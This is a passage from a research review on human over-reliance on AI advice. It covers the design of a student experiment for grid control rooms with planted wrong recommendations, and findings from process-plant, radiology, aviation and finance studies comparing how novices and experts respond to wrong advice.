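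Students then need some experience with the adviser, for example 15 practice recommendations that are all correct. The instructions should state truthfully that the adviser is usually right but can be wrong, and that the student is responsible for the result. A bonus for keeping the grid within its limits gives students a reason to care, although no bonus can reproduce the pressure on an operator who would have to explain a real blackout.

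### Planting the errors

Each student then receives 40 recommendations, five of which are wrong. The errors are of different kinds, and each can be detected from at least one display.

| Kind of error | What the adviser recommends | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | A switching action that is safe only at the forecast wind output | Live wind output |
| Missing outage | Moving power onto a line that is out for maintenance | Outage list |
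| Side effect | An action that relieves one line but would let a failure overload its neighbour | N-1 results |
| Too slow | Starting a power plant that needs three hours, with 40 minutes left | Countdown and procedure |
| Broken rule | Cutting off customers although redispatch would work | Procedure and list of alternatives |

For the old-data error, suppose that after the recommended switching action, the worst single failure would put 60% of the wind power on a line with a limit of 100 MW. The adviser uses an old forecast of 150 MW of wind, so it predicts a safe flow of 90 MW. But the live display shows 190 MW of wind, which would put 114 MW on the line. A student can catch the error by comparing the two wind figures. Switching and also cutting wind output by 25 MW, to 165 MW, would keep the flow to 99 MW.

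The researchers should report the acceptance rate for each kind of error as well as the average. An average of 40% could mean that students accepted about 40% of each kind, or that they accepted nearly all the errors caused by old data and almost none of those that broke a rule. A developer would respond very differently to these two results.

Some of the correct recommendations should look odd. If they all look ordinary, students can score well by rejecting anything unusual. The researchers should run all 40 recommendations through a full power-flow calculation and then ask someone with control room experience to review them. An hour or two of a retired operator's time is worth arranging, because the count will be inaccurate if an expert would defend a recommendation labeled "wrong".

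Researchers can also let errors arise by themselves. AI4REALNET has a second version of its 36-substation grid that adds noise to the observations the AI agent receives. An experimenter could give the adviser this noisy data and show students the true data. Some recommendations would then be wrong, and the students' displays would contain the evidence. These errors would probably look more natural than invented ones. But the researcher can't control how many there are or how hard they are to spot, so it would be sensible to generate several hundred recommendations and select from them.

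Errors that only local knowledge would expose have to stay out, because they can't test a student's judgement.

### Time pressure and order

Each student has three minutes for each of half the decisions and one minute for each of the rest. The researchers should adjust these limits after a small trial so that the shorter one is tight but still leaves time to open one or two displays. Time limits like these can imitate real-time work but not planning for the next day.

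Each student should use only one version of the display, because someone who had already used the new version would have learned which assumptions to question and would keep questioning them when using the old one. The researchers therefore assign each student to a version at random.

Every student works under both time limits, so the researchers have to balance the order. Half of each group starts with the long limit and half with the short one. Within each half, some students get the old-data, side-effect and broken-rule errors under the short limit and the other two errors under the long limit. The rest get the reverse. With these four schedules, practice, fatigue and the difficulty of particular errors affect both time limits about equally.

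### How many students the experiment needs

Suppose first that each student receives only one wrong recommendation. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the acceptance rates with the old and new displays, and *p̄* is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With *p*₁ = 0.4, *p*₂ = 0.2 and *p̄* = 0.3, the two terms in the square brackets are about 1.27 and 0.53. The square of their sum is about 3.25, and dividing that by 0.04 gives just over 81. The experiment therefore needs 82 students in each group, or 164 in all.

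The experiment needs fewer students if each one receives five wrong recommendations. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.3, the correction for repeated trials is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. Each student's five decisions then count as 5 ÷ 2.2, or about 2.3, independent decisions, so each group needs about 36 people, nine for each of the four schedules.

| Wrong recommendations per student | Students needed in each group |
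|---|---|
| 1 | 82 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 5 | 36 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 20 | 28 |

Giving each student more wrong recommendations reduces the number of students needed, but most of that reduction comes from the first few. The experiment still needs at least about 25 people in each group, however many wrong recommendations each student receives, because more decisions from the same person can't show how people differ.

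These figures depend on guesses about the correlation and the size of the improvement. With five errors each, the experiment would need 49 students per group if the correlation is 0.5 and 23 if it is 0.1. The size of the improvement matters even more. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes 356 students per group with one error each, or 157 with five. An experiment with 36 students per group could easily miss an improvement of that size, and it is too small to show reliably whether the display helps less under time pressure.

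### Why frequent errors make people suspicious

Planting ten or 20 errors can change how much students check, because people check more when a check is more likely to find an error. Suppose a full check takes time worth one point to a student, and accepting a wrong recommendation loses 20 points. If a check always finds the error, checking every recommendation is worthwhile only when more than 5% are wrong. In this experiment, 12.5% are wrong, so a sensible student checks everything. If the adviser were wrong only 2% of the time, the same student would sensibly check much less and miss more errors.

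Over-reliance will probably be lower in the laboratory than it would be with a more reliable tool. Students may also guess the purpose of the study as soon as they hear the words "AI adviser", and the first error they catch will confirm their guess. Their responses to later errors then show how well people find mistakes when they are looking for them. This is useful, but the developer is asking about people who have come to expect good advice.

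The purest solution is to give each student one wrong recommendation after a long run of right ones. With 20 recommendations per student, the error rate is 5%, and no earlier mistake has put the student on guard. But this design needs 164 students, compared with 72 for the design with five errors. If training takes two hours and each recommendation takes an average of two minutes, the one-error design takes about 437 hours in total and the five-error design takes 240.

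Researchers who choose five errors can still limit the suspicion in several ways:

- They can place the first error late, after at least ten right recommendations, and vary which kind comes first.
- They can give students a second job, such as acknowledging alarms, so that judging the adviser is not obviously the point of the study.
- They can move on to the next problem without showing the result of each decision, so that students don't find out how many errors they have missed.
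- They can analyse the first error separately. With 36 students per group, this comparison has only about a 46% chance of detecting the fall from 40% to 20%, so it is a check on the main result and can't replace it.

If the results are hidden, students cannot correct an overload because they never see it. The researchers could let the simulation continue after the last wrong recommendation and time how long each student takes to notice and fix the problem. What students learn at that point cannot affect their earlier decisions.

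A more ambitious study would measure the suspicion directly by giving some students an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time and others one that is wrong 25% of the time. If one group accepts the same planted error much more often than the other, the result from any single error rate is a poor guide to the control room. If the difference is small, researchers can use more errors with less worry about distorting the results.

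### Records and debriefing

The software should record the time of every click, the displays each student opened, the decision, and the highest line loading that would follow from it. It should also save the state of the grid and the exact recommendation so that researchers can replay any trial. Researchers can use these records to distinguish a student who looked at the wind output and misread it from one who accepted the advice after four seconds. A clearer display may help the first student but probably would not help the second.

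Afterwards, the researchers ask each student questions in a fixed order. They first ask what the student thought the study was about, then whether the adviser ever seemed wrong, and if so, when. They reveal the planted errors only after these questions, because students who already know about the errors tend to remember having been suspicious all along. The researchers can then replay a wrong recommendation that the student accepted and ask what made it look right.

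Students agree to take part without knowing that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, so an ethics committee should approve the plan in advance, and students should be able to withdraw their data once they have been told. In a single engineering department, 72 students are likely to know one another, so the researchers should ask them not to tell their classmates about the wrong advice and should run all the sessions within a week or two.

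## What have control room experiments with students and AI advice found?

The closest published match to a grid control room experiment with students and AI advice took place in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Ninety-two people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, dealt with three faults, and a quarter of them had an AI adviser. The advice made people faster on the two easier faults, but there is no good evidence that it prevented failures on any of the three. The researchers did not deliberately add errors to the advice, so the experiment can't show how often people accept bad advice.

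### The plant and its faults

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a simulated plant that reacts methanol with air to make formaldehyde. The plant has six sections and 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. Each participant worked alone with three screens. One showed the whole plant, another showed one section up close, and the third was a support panel with a list of alarms, a graph of important readings and, for some participants, procedures and AI advice.

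After 35 to 50 minutes of training, each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Scenario 1:** The automatic control of the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally fills the space that methanol leaves as the pump draws it out. Without it, the pressure falls, and the tank may let in air or implode. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
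- **Scenario 2:** The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- **Scenario 3:** A cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor and sets off a flood of alarms. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the participant has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor's temperature under control until the 18th minute.

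All participants faced the scenarios in this order, so the hardest fault came when they had the most practice but were probably also the most tired.

### How the AI produced its advice

The adviser in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) combined two methods. The main one was an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links readings, faults, possible actions and the cost of accidents. The researchers built it from the plant's physical equations and expert knowledge.

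The software first looks for readings that don't fit together. If the readings are *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, it calculates

conflict = log[*P*(*e*₁) × … × *P*(*e*ₙ) ÷ *P*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ)]

A positive result means that the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but the two coincide only 1% of the time. The ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.01 = 9, so the result is positive. The software then adds possible faults to the calculation. If adding a faulty control valve makes the result negative, that fault explains the readings, and the software reports it.

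Next, the software compares actions by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one nitrogen setting leaves a 10% chance of a tank explosion that costs $1 million, and another leaves a 1% chance, the expected losses are $100,000 and $10,000, so the software recommends the second. It looks ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps, so it can warn participants before an alarm sounds.

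The diagram can recommend only a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with rewards for keeping readings near their targets), picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If this value falls outside the diagram's range, participants see only the range. This check does not help if the diagram has identified the wrong fault.

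Mietkiewicz and colleagues considered a model of the entire plant infeasible, so they built one specifically for scenario 3. The experiment therefore tested the adviser only on faults its designers had prepared it for. A grid tool will eventually be used in situations its designers did not foresee.

### Four groups, one experiment

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with one more form of support than the last.

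| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

The first addition, which the researchers call "alarm rationalisation", meant that groups 2 to 4 saw alarms in yellow, orange or red according to priority, while group 1 saw them all in white. Comparing groups 3 and 4 shows the effect of the AI advice.

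At least six papers draw on this experiment:

- Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe the records from all 92 people.
- In the paper that sets out the design, Amazu and colleagues also analyse how 84 of the 92 rated the alarms and procedures.
- Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe the mistakes that the researchers saw people make.
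- Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analyse the simulator logs of 87 people from all four groups.
- Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare 48 people from groups 3 and 4.
- Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compare the same two groups but give the total as 47.

These papers have participants in common, so adding up their samples gives 463 people, five times the real number. For the same reason, agreement between two of the papers isn't independent confirmation of a finding. The papers also don't explain why the AI group has 23 people in some and 25 in others.

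### Speed and failures

The 2025 analysis has the fullest comparison of groups 3 and 4. A run counted as a failure if the plant shut down, if the tank pressure did not recover or, in scenario 3, if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm.

| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Shorter with AI (*p* < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (*p* < 0.001) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.153) |
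| Time to recover the pressure | Shorter with AI (*p* < 0.001) | Shorter with AI (*p* < 0.001) | Not applicable |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI (*p* < 0.001) | Fewer with AI (*p* = 0.008) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.386) |
| Failures | No significant difference (*p* = 1) | No significant difference (*p* = 1) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.176) |

The gains in speed are convincing. Amazu and colleagues ran 34 tests on these two groups, but the speed results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The size of the gains is harder to judge because the tables contain *p*-values but no average times.

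Almost everyone succeeded in scenario 1, so there were few failures for the AI to prevent. Scenario 3 had many more, but the results are unclear. Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the data and published each model's estimate of the chance of success.

| Estimated chance of success | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 2, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
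| Scenario 2, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Scenario 3, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Scenario 3, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In scenario 3, the AI group ranks best in the regression and second worst in the Bayesian network. The regression is less trustworthy here because it treats the group number as a quantity from 1 to 4. This assumes that every extra form of support helps by a similar amount, so the regression could hardly have shown that the AI did harm.

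The Bayesian estimates are also very uncertain. If they were simple success rates among 21 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect in scenario 3 would run from −34 to +24 percentage points. The experiment is too small to rule out either a large benefit or serious harm.

Group 2, which had coloured alarms, failed less often than group 1 in scenario 3 (*p* = 0.034). This was the only significant difference in failures between neighbouring groups, and colouring alarms involves no AI. The result was one of 31 tests on those two groups and could be chance, but it is a good reason to compare an AI tool with the best cheap alternative as well as with the existing control room.

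Abbas and colleagues report that an earlier experiment in a simulated nuclear plant, by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), did find fewer mistakes. Its 32 graduate students, who first had to pass a qualification test, used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The software reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. The results may differ partly because those students only had to choose a procedure, whereas people in scenario 3 also had to steer a reactor by hand while many alarms were going off.

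### Workload and situation awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (*p* = 0.59). Of its six ratings, only frustration was lower in the AI group (*p* = 0.02 or 0.04, depending on the test). That difference would not be significant after a strict correction for six ratings. Yet they write in their abstract that the tool can reduce cognitive workload.

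The groups did not differ significantly when participants rated their own situation awareness, but the AI group did significantly worse when researchers tested their awareness with questions during the scenarios and scored the answers from 1 to 5. People who follow a short list of steps may not need to work out what is happening in the plant, and may not realise that they have missed anything.

However, the two groups answered different questions. Researchers asked participants without AI which alarm they should check first and why the alarm had gone off. They asked the AI group what the advice was about and whether it was clear. They began questioning the AI group as early as the second minute, while most other participants got their first question around the sixth.

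The third question, about what the participant's action would change in the plant, was worded the same for everyone, and the AI group scored significantly lower on it too, so wording can't explain the whole gap. The timing of the questions still might, and so might the scoring, because the researchers who judged the answers could see who had the AI. A better test would ask both groups identical questions at the same points and have someone score the answers without knowing which group they came from.

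The published summaries are unreliable on situation awareness. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract and conclusion that it increased with the AI, but in their results and discussion that it fell.

### Was it the AI or a better procedure?

The software warned the AI group of the fault early, named the cause, cut the procedure down to the steps that applied, and supplied an exact setting. Group 3 had only the alarms and the full on-screen procedures, which participants had to search on their own. The experiment can therefore show that the combined help made people faster, but not which part of it did.

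The early warning alone could account for much of the gain. The researchers timed everyone from the start of the fault, so a participant who learned of it before the first alarm had a head start. The short procedure may have helped too, and an engineer could write one without any AI.

Two extra groups would help separate these explanations. One would get the early warning without advice, and the other would get the warning with a short procedure written in advance. If the second group did as well as the AI group, the developers would know the calculated settings added little.

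### How people treated the advice

Amazu and colleagues observed that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions straight away, and others accidentally skipped important steps. People who tried to follow both the procedures and the AI sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI.

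This looks like under-reliance, but the researchers did not calculate a rate. A participant who ignored the AI and followed the procedure might still have taken the right action. The simulator recorded when participants pressed a button to accept a suggestion, but they often forgot to press it, so a missing press is weak evidence that they rejected the suggestion.

Over-reliance is even harder to assess because the researchers did not deliberately give bad advice. Some of the advice did fail. In scenario 2, the software first identified the control valve as the cause and found the failed nitrogen supply only after checking again ten seconds later. In scenario 3, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not solve the problem, and then recommended calling the supervisor. But these were reasonable first steps in finding a fault, so accepting them was not poor judgement.

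Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as "ideally optimal" and counted any difference between the AI's value and the participant's as the participant's error. Under this scoring, a participant who corrected a mistake by the AI would get a worse score than one who copied it.

Abbas and colleagues defend their assumption that the AI's advice was good by pointing out that people who strayed further from its recommended values tended to have worse outcomes. This is some evidence for the assumption, but people who were struggling with the simulator may have been both slower to follow the advice and worse at controlling the plant. Abbas and colleagues also looked for correlations above 0.4 among dozens of measures. In a group of 25 people, two unrelated measures will have a correlation that strong about 5% of the time. Thirty unrelated measures would form 435 pairs, so about 20 pairs would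 reach that level by chance.

### Advice for operators, based on students

Most of the papers acknowledge that the participants were not operators. Abbas and colleagues describe them as non-expert students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Even so, Amazu and colleagues use the experiment to recommend that real control rooms hide the AI's suggestions at first, encourage operators to rely on their own expertise, and let them ask for the suggestions if they get stuck.

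The experiment does not support this advice, though it may still be good. The students had little expertise to rely on, and no group had to wait for the AI's suggestions. The clearest result was that people acted sooner when the AI alerted them to a fault early, and a delay could remove that benefit. One compromise would be to show the warning at once and the recommended action later, but the experiment did not test this.

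Other findings depend less on who took part. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An experienced operator could easily make the same mistake. In scenario 3, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Operators may be better at this, but the result suggests checking, when they test a tool, whether they read its advice in an emergency.

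### Predicting failures from behaviour

In the 2025 analysis, Amazu and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a participant's behaviour that a run would end in failure. If so, a control room could offer help in time without having operators wear sensors. The models were given the scenario, the group and several measures from the simulator's logs, such as reaction time, the number of alarms and the number of close-up displays the participant opened.

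They trained the Bayesian network on some of the runs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. These are the average results:

| | Model predicts success | Model predicts failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Run succeeds** | 55.5 | 3.5 |
| **Run fails** | 5.1 | 17.9 |

The model was right 89.5% of the time. Since 72% of the runs succeeded, always predicting success would be right 72% of the time. Going by the published success rates, predicting failure in scenario 3 and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time, without using any information about behaviour. The other measures therefore add only about seven percentage points.

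Even this gain is partly illusory, because some measures reflect the failure itself. The number of alarms was the best predictor, but it covers the whole run, including any alarms that went off because the participant had lost control. In scenario 3, "response time" meant how long the participant kept working before the temperature shot up, which is nearly the outcome itself. A control room tool would have to make its prediction before the alarms and the temperature rise.

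The random splits may also overstate how accurate the model would be for a new student. Each person completed three runs, and Amazu and colleagues don't report keeping all three together when splitting the data, so the model may have been tested on people whose other runs it had trained on. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy for a different model in scenario 3, but they don't describe testing it on people it had not trained on.

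Neither figure is much evidence about operators, whose behaviour may have a different meaning. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening many displays can be a sign of poor situation awareness, yet in their regression, people who opened more displays failed less often. An operator might open several because they are lost or because they are checking the AI's advice. In the Rancor experiment, workload was associated with errors among students but hardly at all among operators.

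Failures are also much rarer in a real control room, which would make most warnings false. In the test data, the model caught 78% of failures and raised a false alarm in about 6% of successful runs. If it did equally well with operators who fail in 1% of incidents, then out of 10,000 incidents it would catch 78 of the 100 failures and raise about 580 false alarms. Roughly seven out of eight warnings would be false.

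## Do novices and experts respond differently to wrong AI advice?

A developer who tests a tool on students needs to know whether operators would accept the same wrong advice. No published experiment seems to have given wrong AI advice to both students and operators in a control room, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, with some from aviation and finance. In these experiments, less experienced people usually accept more wrong advice, but experienced people accept a lot of it too. For a developer who uses students to choose between designs, it matters more whether a design change affects both groups in the same way, and there is less evidence on that.

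### What expertise might change

People show automation bias when they accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Novices seem more likely to do this, because they may not understand the contradicting information. Experts might instead show algorithm aversion, distrusting a program's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

But experts might also become complacent and check a tool too rarely because it has been right for years. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

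Operators draw on their experience with the grid to spot bad advice, but their complacency depends on their experience with the tool. An operator with 20 years on shift may have used the tool for only a week. Most of the experiments below compare people with different amounts of job experience, not tool experience, so they can't show whether years of good advice would make an expert complacent.

Experts can check advice against local knowledge that students lack. They also recognise familiar patterns, so bad advice may look odd to them before they can explain why. But relying on familiar patterns could also lead them to accept bad advice that resembles the usual remedy.

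People's responses to wrong advice depend on their confidence as well as their skill. Suppose a tool is right 85% of the time. A student who is right 60% of the time alone does better by always following the tool, even though that means accepting all its errors. An operator who is right 95% of the time does better by always ignoring it and missing its useful corrections. But people act on how good they think they are, which may be wrong. The students who practised on Rancor for weeks rated their own situation awareness far higher than operators rated theirs, so students may defer to a tool less than their skill would justify.

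Accountability, which students in a laboratory don't face, could make experts either more or less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Someone who has to answer for a blackout has a good reason to check the advice, but may also find it hard to defend overruling the software. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up AI findings they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences.

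### Wrong advice in medicine

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there.

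| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly with right advice | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| False aneurysms rated "certainly absent" without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| False aneurysms rated "certainly absent" with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |

Both experiments suggest that experience helps protect people from wrong advice, but the size of the effect differed. When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced mammogram readers were right less than half the time. The very experienced aneurysm readers were apparently unaffected, but there were only three of them, so one unusually careful reader could account for much of the result.

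The inexperienced aneurysm readers also gained the most from the software. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. If an interface had made them ignore the AI, they would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more aneurysms.

The results of the largest experiment are less reassuring about expertise. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays. Every X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

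| Result on the two X-rays with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses wrong | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| One wrong, one right | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Both diagnoses right | 28.3% | 17.3% |

These figures imply that radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and other physicians in about 62%. But radiologists were also more accurate when the advice was right. Getting wrong rather than right advice reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. The radiologists may have been better at reading X-rays without being any less swayed by advice. Everyone in the experiment received advice, so the results can't show how many of the errors the advice caused.

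In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked at X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations. On those, the students' accuracy fell from 59.0% before seeing any AI output to 49.4% afterwards, while the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students also said more often that the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds (32.7% against 19.3%). But the differences in accuracy between the two groups were not statistically significant, each person saw only three examinations, and many used a phone.

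*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much bigger gap. When the software was wrong, trainees never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained clinicians reached it 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians also did worse with right advice (56%) than with wrong advice, which probably reflects the tiny sample and the difficulty of particular cases.

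### Whether experts reject good advice

Experts may accept wrong advice less often simply because they accept all advice less often. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports some sign of this among expert quiz players, who under-relied on AI in 3.9% of opportunities and over-relied on it in 1.7%. These figures cover only experts, so they don't show whether novices would have used the help better.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a contrary result. Medical students and doctors diagnosed ear infections with advice from an invented AI. An index of how far the AI misled people was 1.4 among students and 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. An index of how far people stuck to their own wrong diagnoses when the AI could have corrected them was also higher among students, at 1.1 compared with 0.68 among those doctors. The students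 were therefore worse at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. If students lack the ability to tell good advice from bad, making them more suspicious of a tool would not make them good substitutes for experts.

Experts' stated opinions of AI do not reliably predict how much they rely on it. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on AI investment advice, people with more expertise rated the AI higher on moral trust but moved less towards its recommendations. The engineer in the ACAT pilot, however, both distrusted the tool and often avoided it.

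### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Air traffic control is closer to grid operation than radiology is, because controllers watch a changing system and act on it. Borst, Westin and Hilburn (2012), in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, tested a display that shows which headings would bring an aircraft too close to another. Two aerospace students reacted promptly to its warnings and kept all aircraft safely apart. Three retired controllers were sceptical of the display, and aircraft came too close together in half of their scenarios.

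Five people are far too few for a general conclusion, and the comparison was unfair because the students already knew the display and the controllers had a lower-resolution screen. But the result illustrates a risk for developers, because a trial with only the students would have suggested that people adapt to the display easily.

Dijkstra, Tisza and their colleagues argue that novices may sometimes be the better participants, particularly when a new display greatly changes existing work. They propose dividing a decision into steps, then identifying which steps a novice could learn and at which steps an expert might struggle to abandon old habits. This helps a TSO decide whom to recruit, but if it plans to give the tool to its existing operators, it still has to find out how they cope with the change.

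Controllers also seem to prefer advice that matches their own way of solving problems, a match researchers call strategic conformance. Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli found that it affected whether 34 controllers accepted an AI's suggestions and how they rated them. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* describes earlier experiments in which the advice was sometimes a replay of the controller's own previous solution. Controllers rejected these replays 25% of the time. Some may have distrusted the automation, while others may have preferred a different solution that day.

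*Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports a smaller experiment in which nine trainee controllers showed a similar preference for advice that matched their own way of working, but the result was not statistically significant. Engineering students with a few hours' training may not have a settled way of working for the advice to match. They could therefore accept a good switching plan that an operator would reject as unfamiliar, and question a bad one that an operator would trust because it looks normal.

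Some pilots have also kept using automation that was failing. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on complacency, describes an experiment by Riley in which students could let an automated aid sort letters from numbers while they did another task. The proportion who used the aid did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up experiment with pilots, a third used it throughout the failure. Flying experience doesn't help people tell letters from numbers, so the result is weak evidence about how pilots behave in a cockpit. But it suggests that being used to automation is not enough to make people stop using it when it fails.

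### Differences in level and in direction

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new display on students and measures the share of wrong recommendations they accept. The developer cannot see how operators would respond, so the table shows two possibilities for them alongside the students' results.

| | Students | Operators, if only the level differs | Operators, if the direction differs |
|---|---|---|---|
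| Old display | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| New display | 45% | 25% | 45% |
| Effect of the new display | 15 points better | 10 points better | 10 points worse |

If students accept more wrong recommendations than operators do, but the same display is safer for both groups, testing with students overstates the risk of both displays and the developer still chooses the right one. If the new display is safer for students but not for operators, the developer chooses the wrong one. Out of 200 wrong recommendations, operators would then accept 90 with the new display, compared with 70 with the old one.

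This could happen if the new display replaced detailed readings with a short list of checks. Students would benefit because they did not already know what to check. Operators might follow the list and stop looking at a reading that used to alert them to errors. Testing more students would not reveal this problem and would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

A small test with operators may also fail to show that a new display increases over-reliance on wrong advice. Suppose eight operators, four on each display, each receive five wrong recommendations, and decisions by the same operator have a correlation of 0.3. The 95% margin of error on the difference in over-reliance rates between the displays would be about 45 percentage points. The test could easily miss a 10-point increase or make the new display look better.

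### Evidence that one design can have opposite effects

The best evidence of a difference in direction comes from Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026). *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* studied 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. One group received advice every time. The other received none on two of the middle four decisions, and its instructions explained that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the study counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

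| | AI always advises | AI sometimes withholds advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The two effects differ significantly (*p* = 0.016 in the main analysis). The fall among non-experts is not significant by itself, so the evidence that the feature affects the groups differently is stronger than the evidence that it discourages non-experts. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that constantly comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement tires people who think they are experts, and that fewer recommendations reduce this burden.

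About a quarter of the participants counted as experts. The two effects almost exactly cancel out when weighted by group size, so a study that reported only the average would have found that withholding advice made no difference. A developer who tested only non-experts might have dropped a feature that experts responded to well.

The result may not extend to wrong advice or to professionals, because all the advice was right and "expert" meant someone in the top 30% for self-rated financial skill. Keeping a first choice was also not always a mistake, because each problem had two good answers and the AI sometimes recommended switching from one to the other. A feature that makes experts more receptive to right advice could also make them accept more wrong advice, which would be harmful in a control room.

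*Annie, Are You Okay?* provides some evidence against such reversals. Less expert investors moved more towards the AI on every behavioural measure, but there was no reliable sign that personalising the AI's style or its use of context affected the two groups differently. The groups seem to differ only in how far they moved towards the AI. However, the high-expertise groups had only 36 to 52 people for each version of a feature, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in the direction of a feature's effect.

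Rainey and colleagues also found suggestive differences between students and qualified radiographers. Before showing the AI's diagnosis, they showed a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it. The students' accuracy fell from 49.9% to 45.6% with the heatmap, while the radiographers' hardly changed (57.4% to 57.5%). On X-rays with a real injury or disease, all the AI output together lowered the students' accuracy by 3.4 points and raised the radiographers' by 16.4. With so few examinations, these differences could be chance, but they are a good reason to test explanations with experts before adopting them. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for physicians who were not specialists in the task, and a developer could not assume that specialists would benefit too.

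### How far medical evidence applies to the grid

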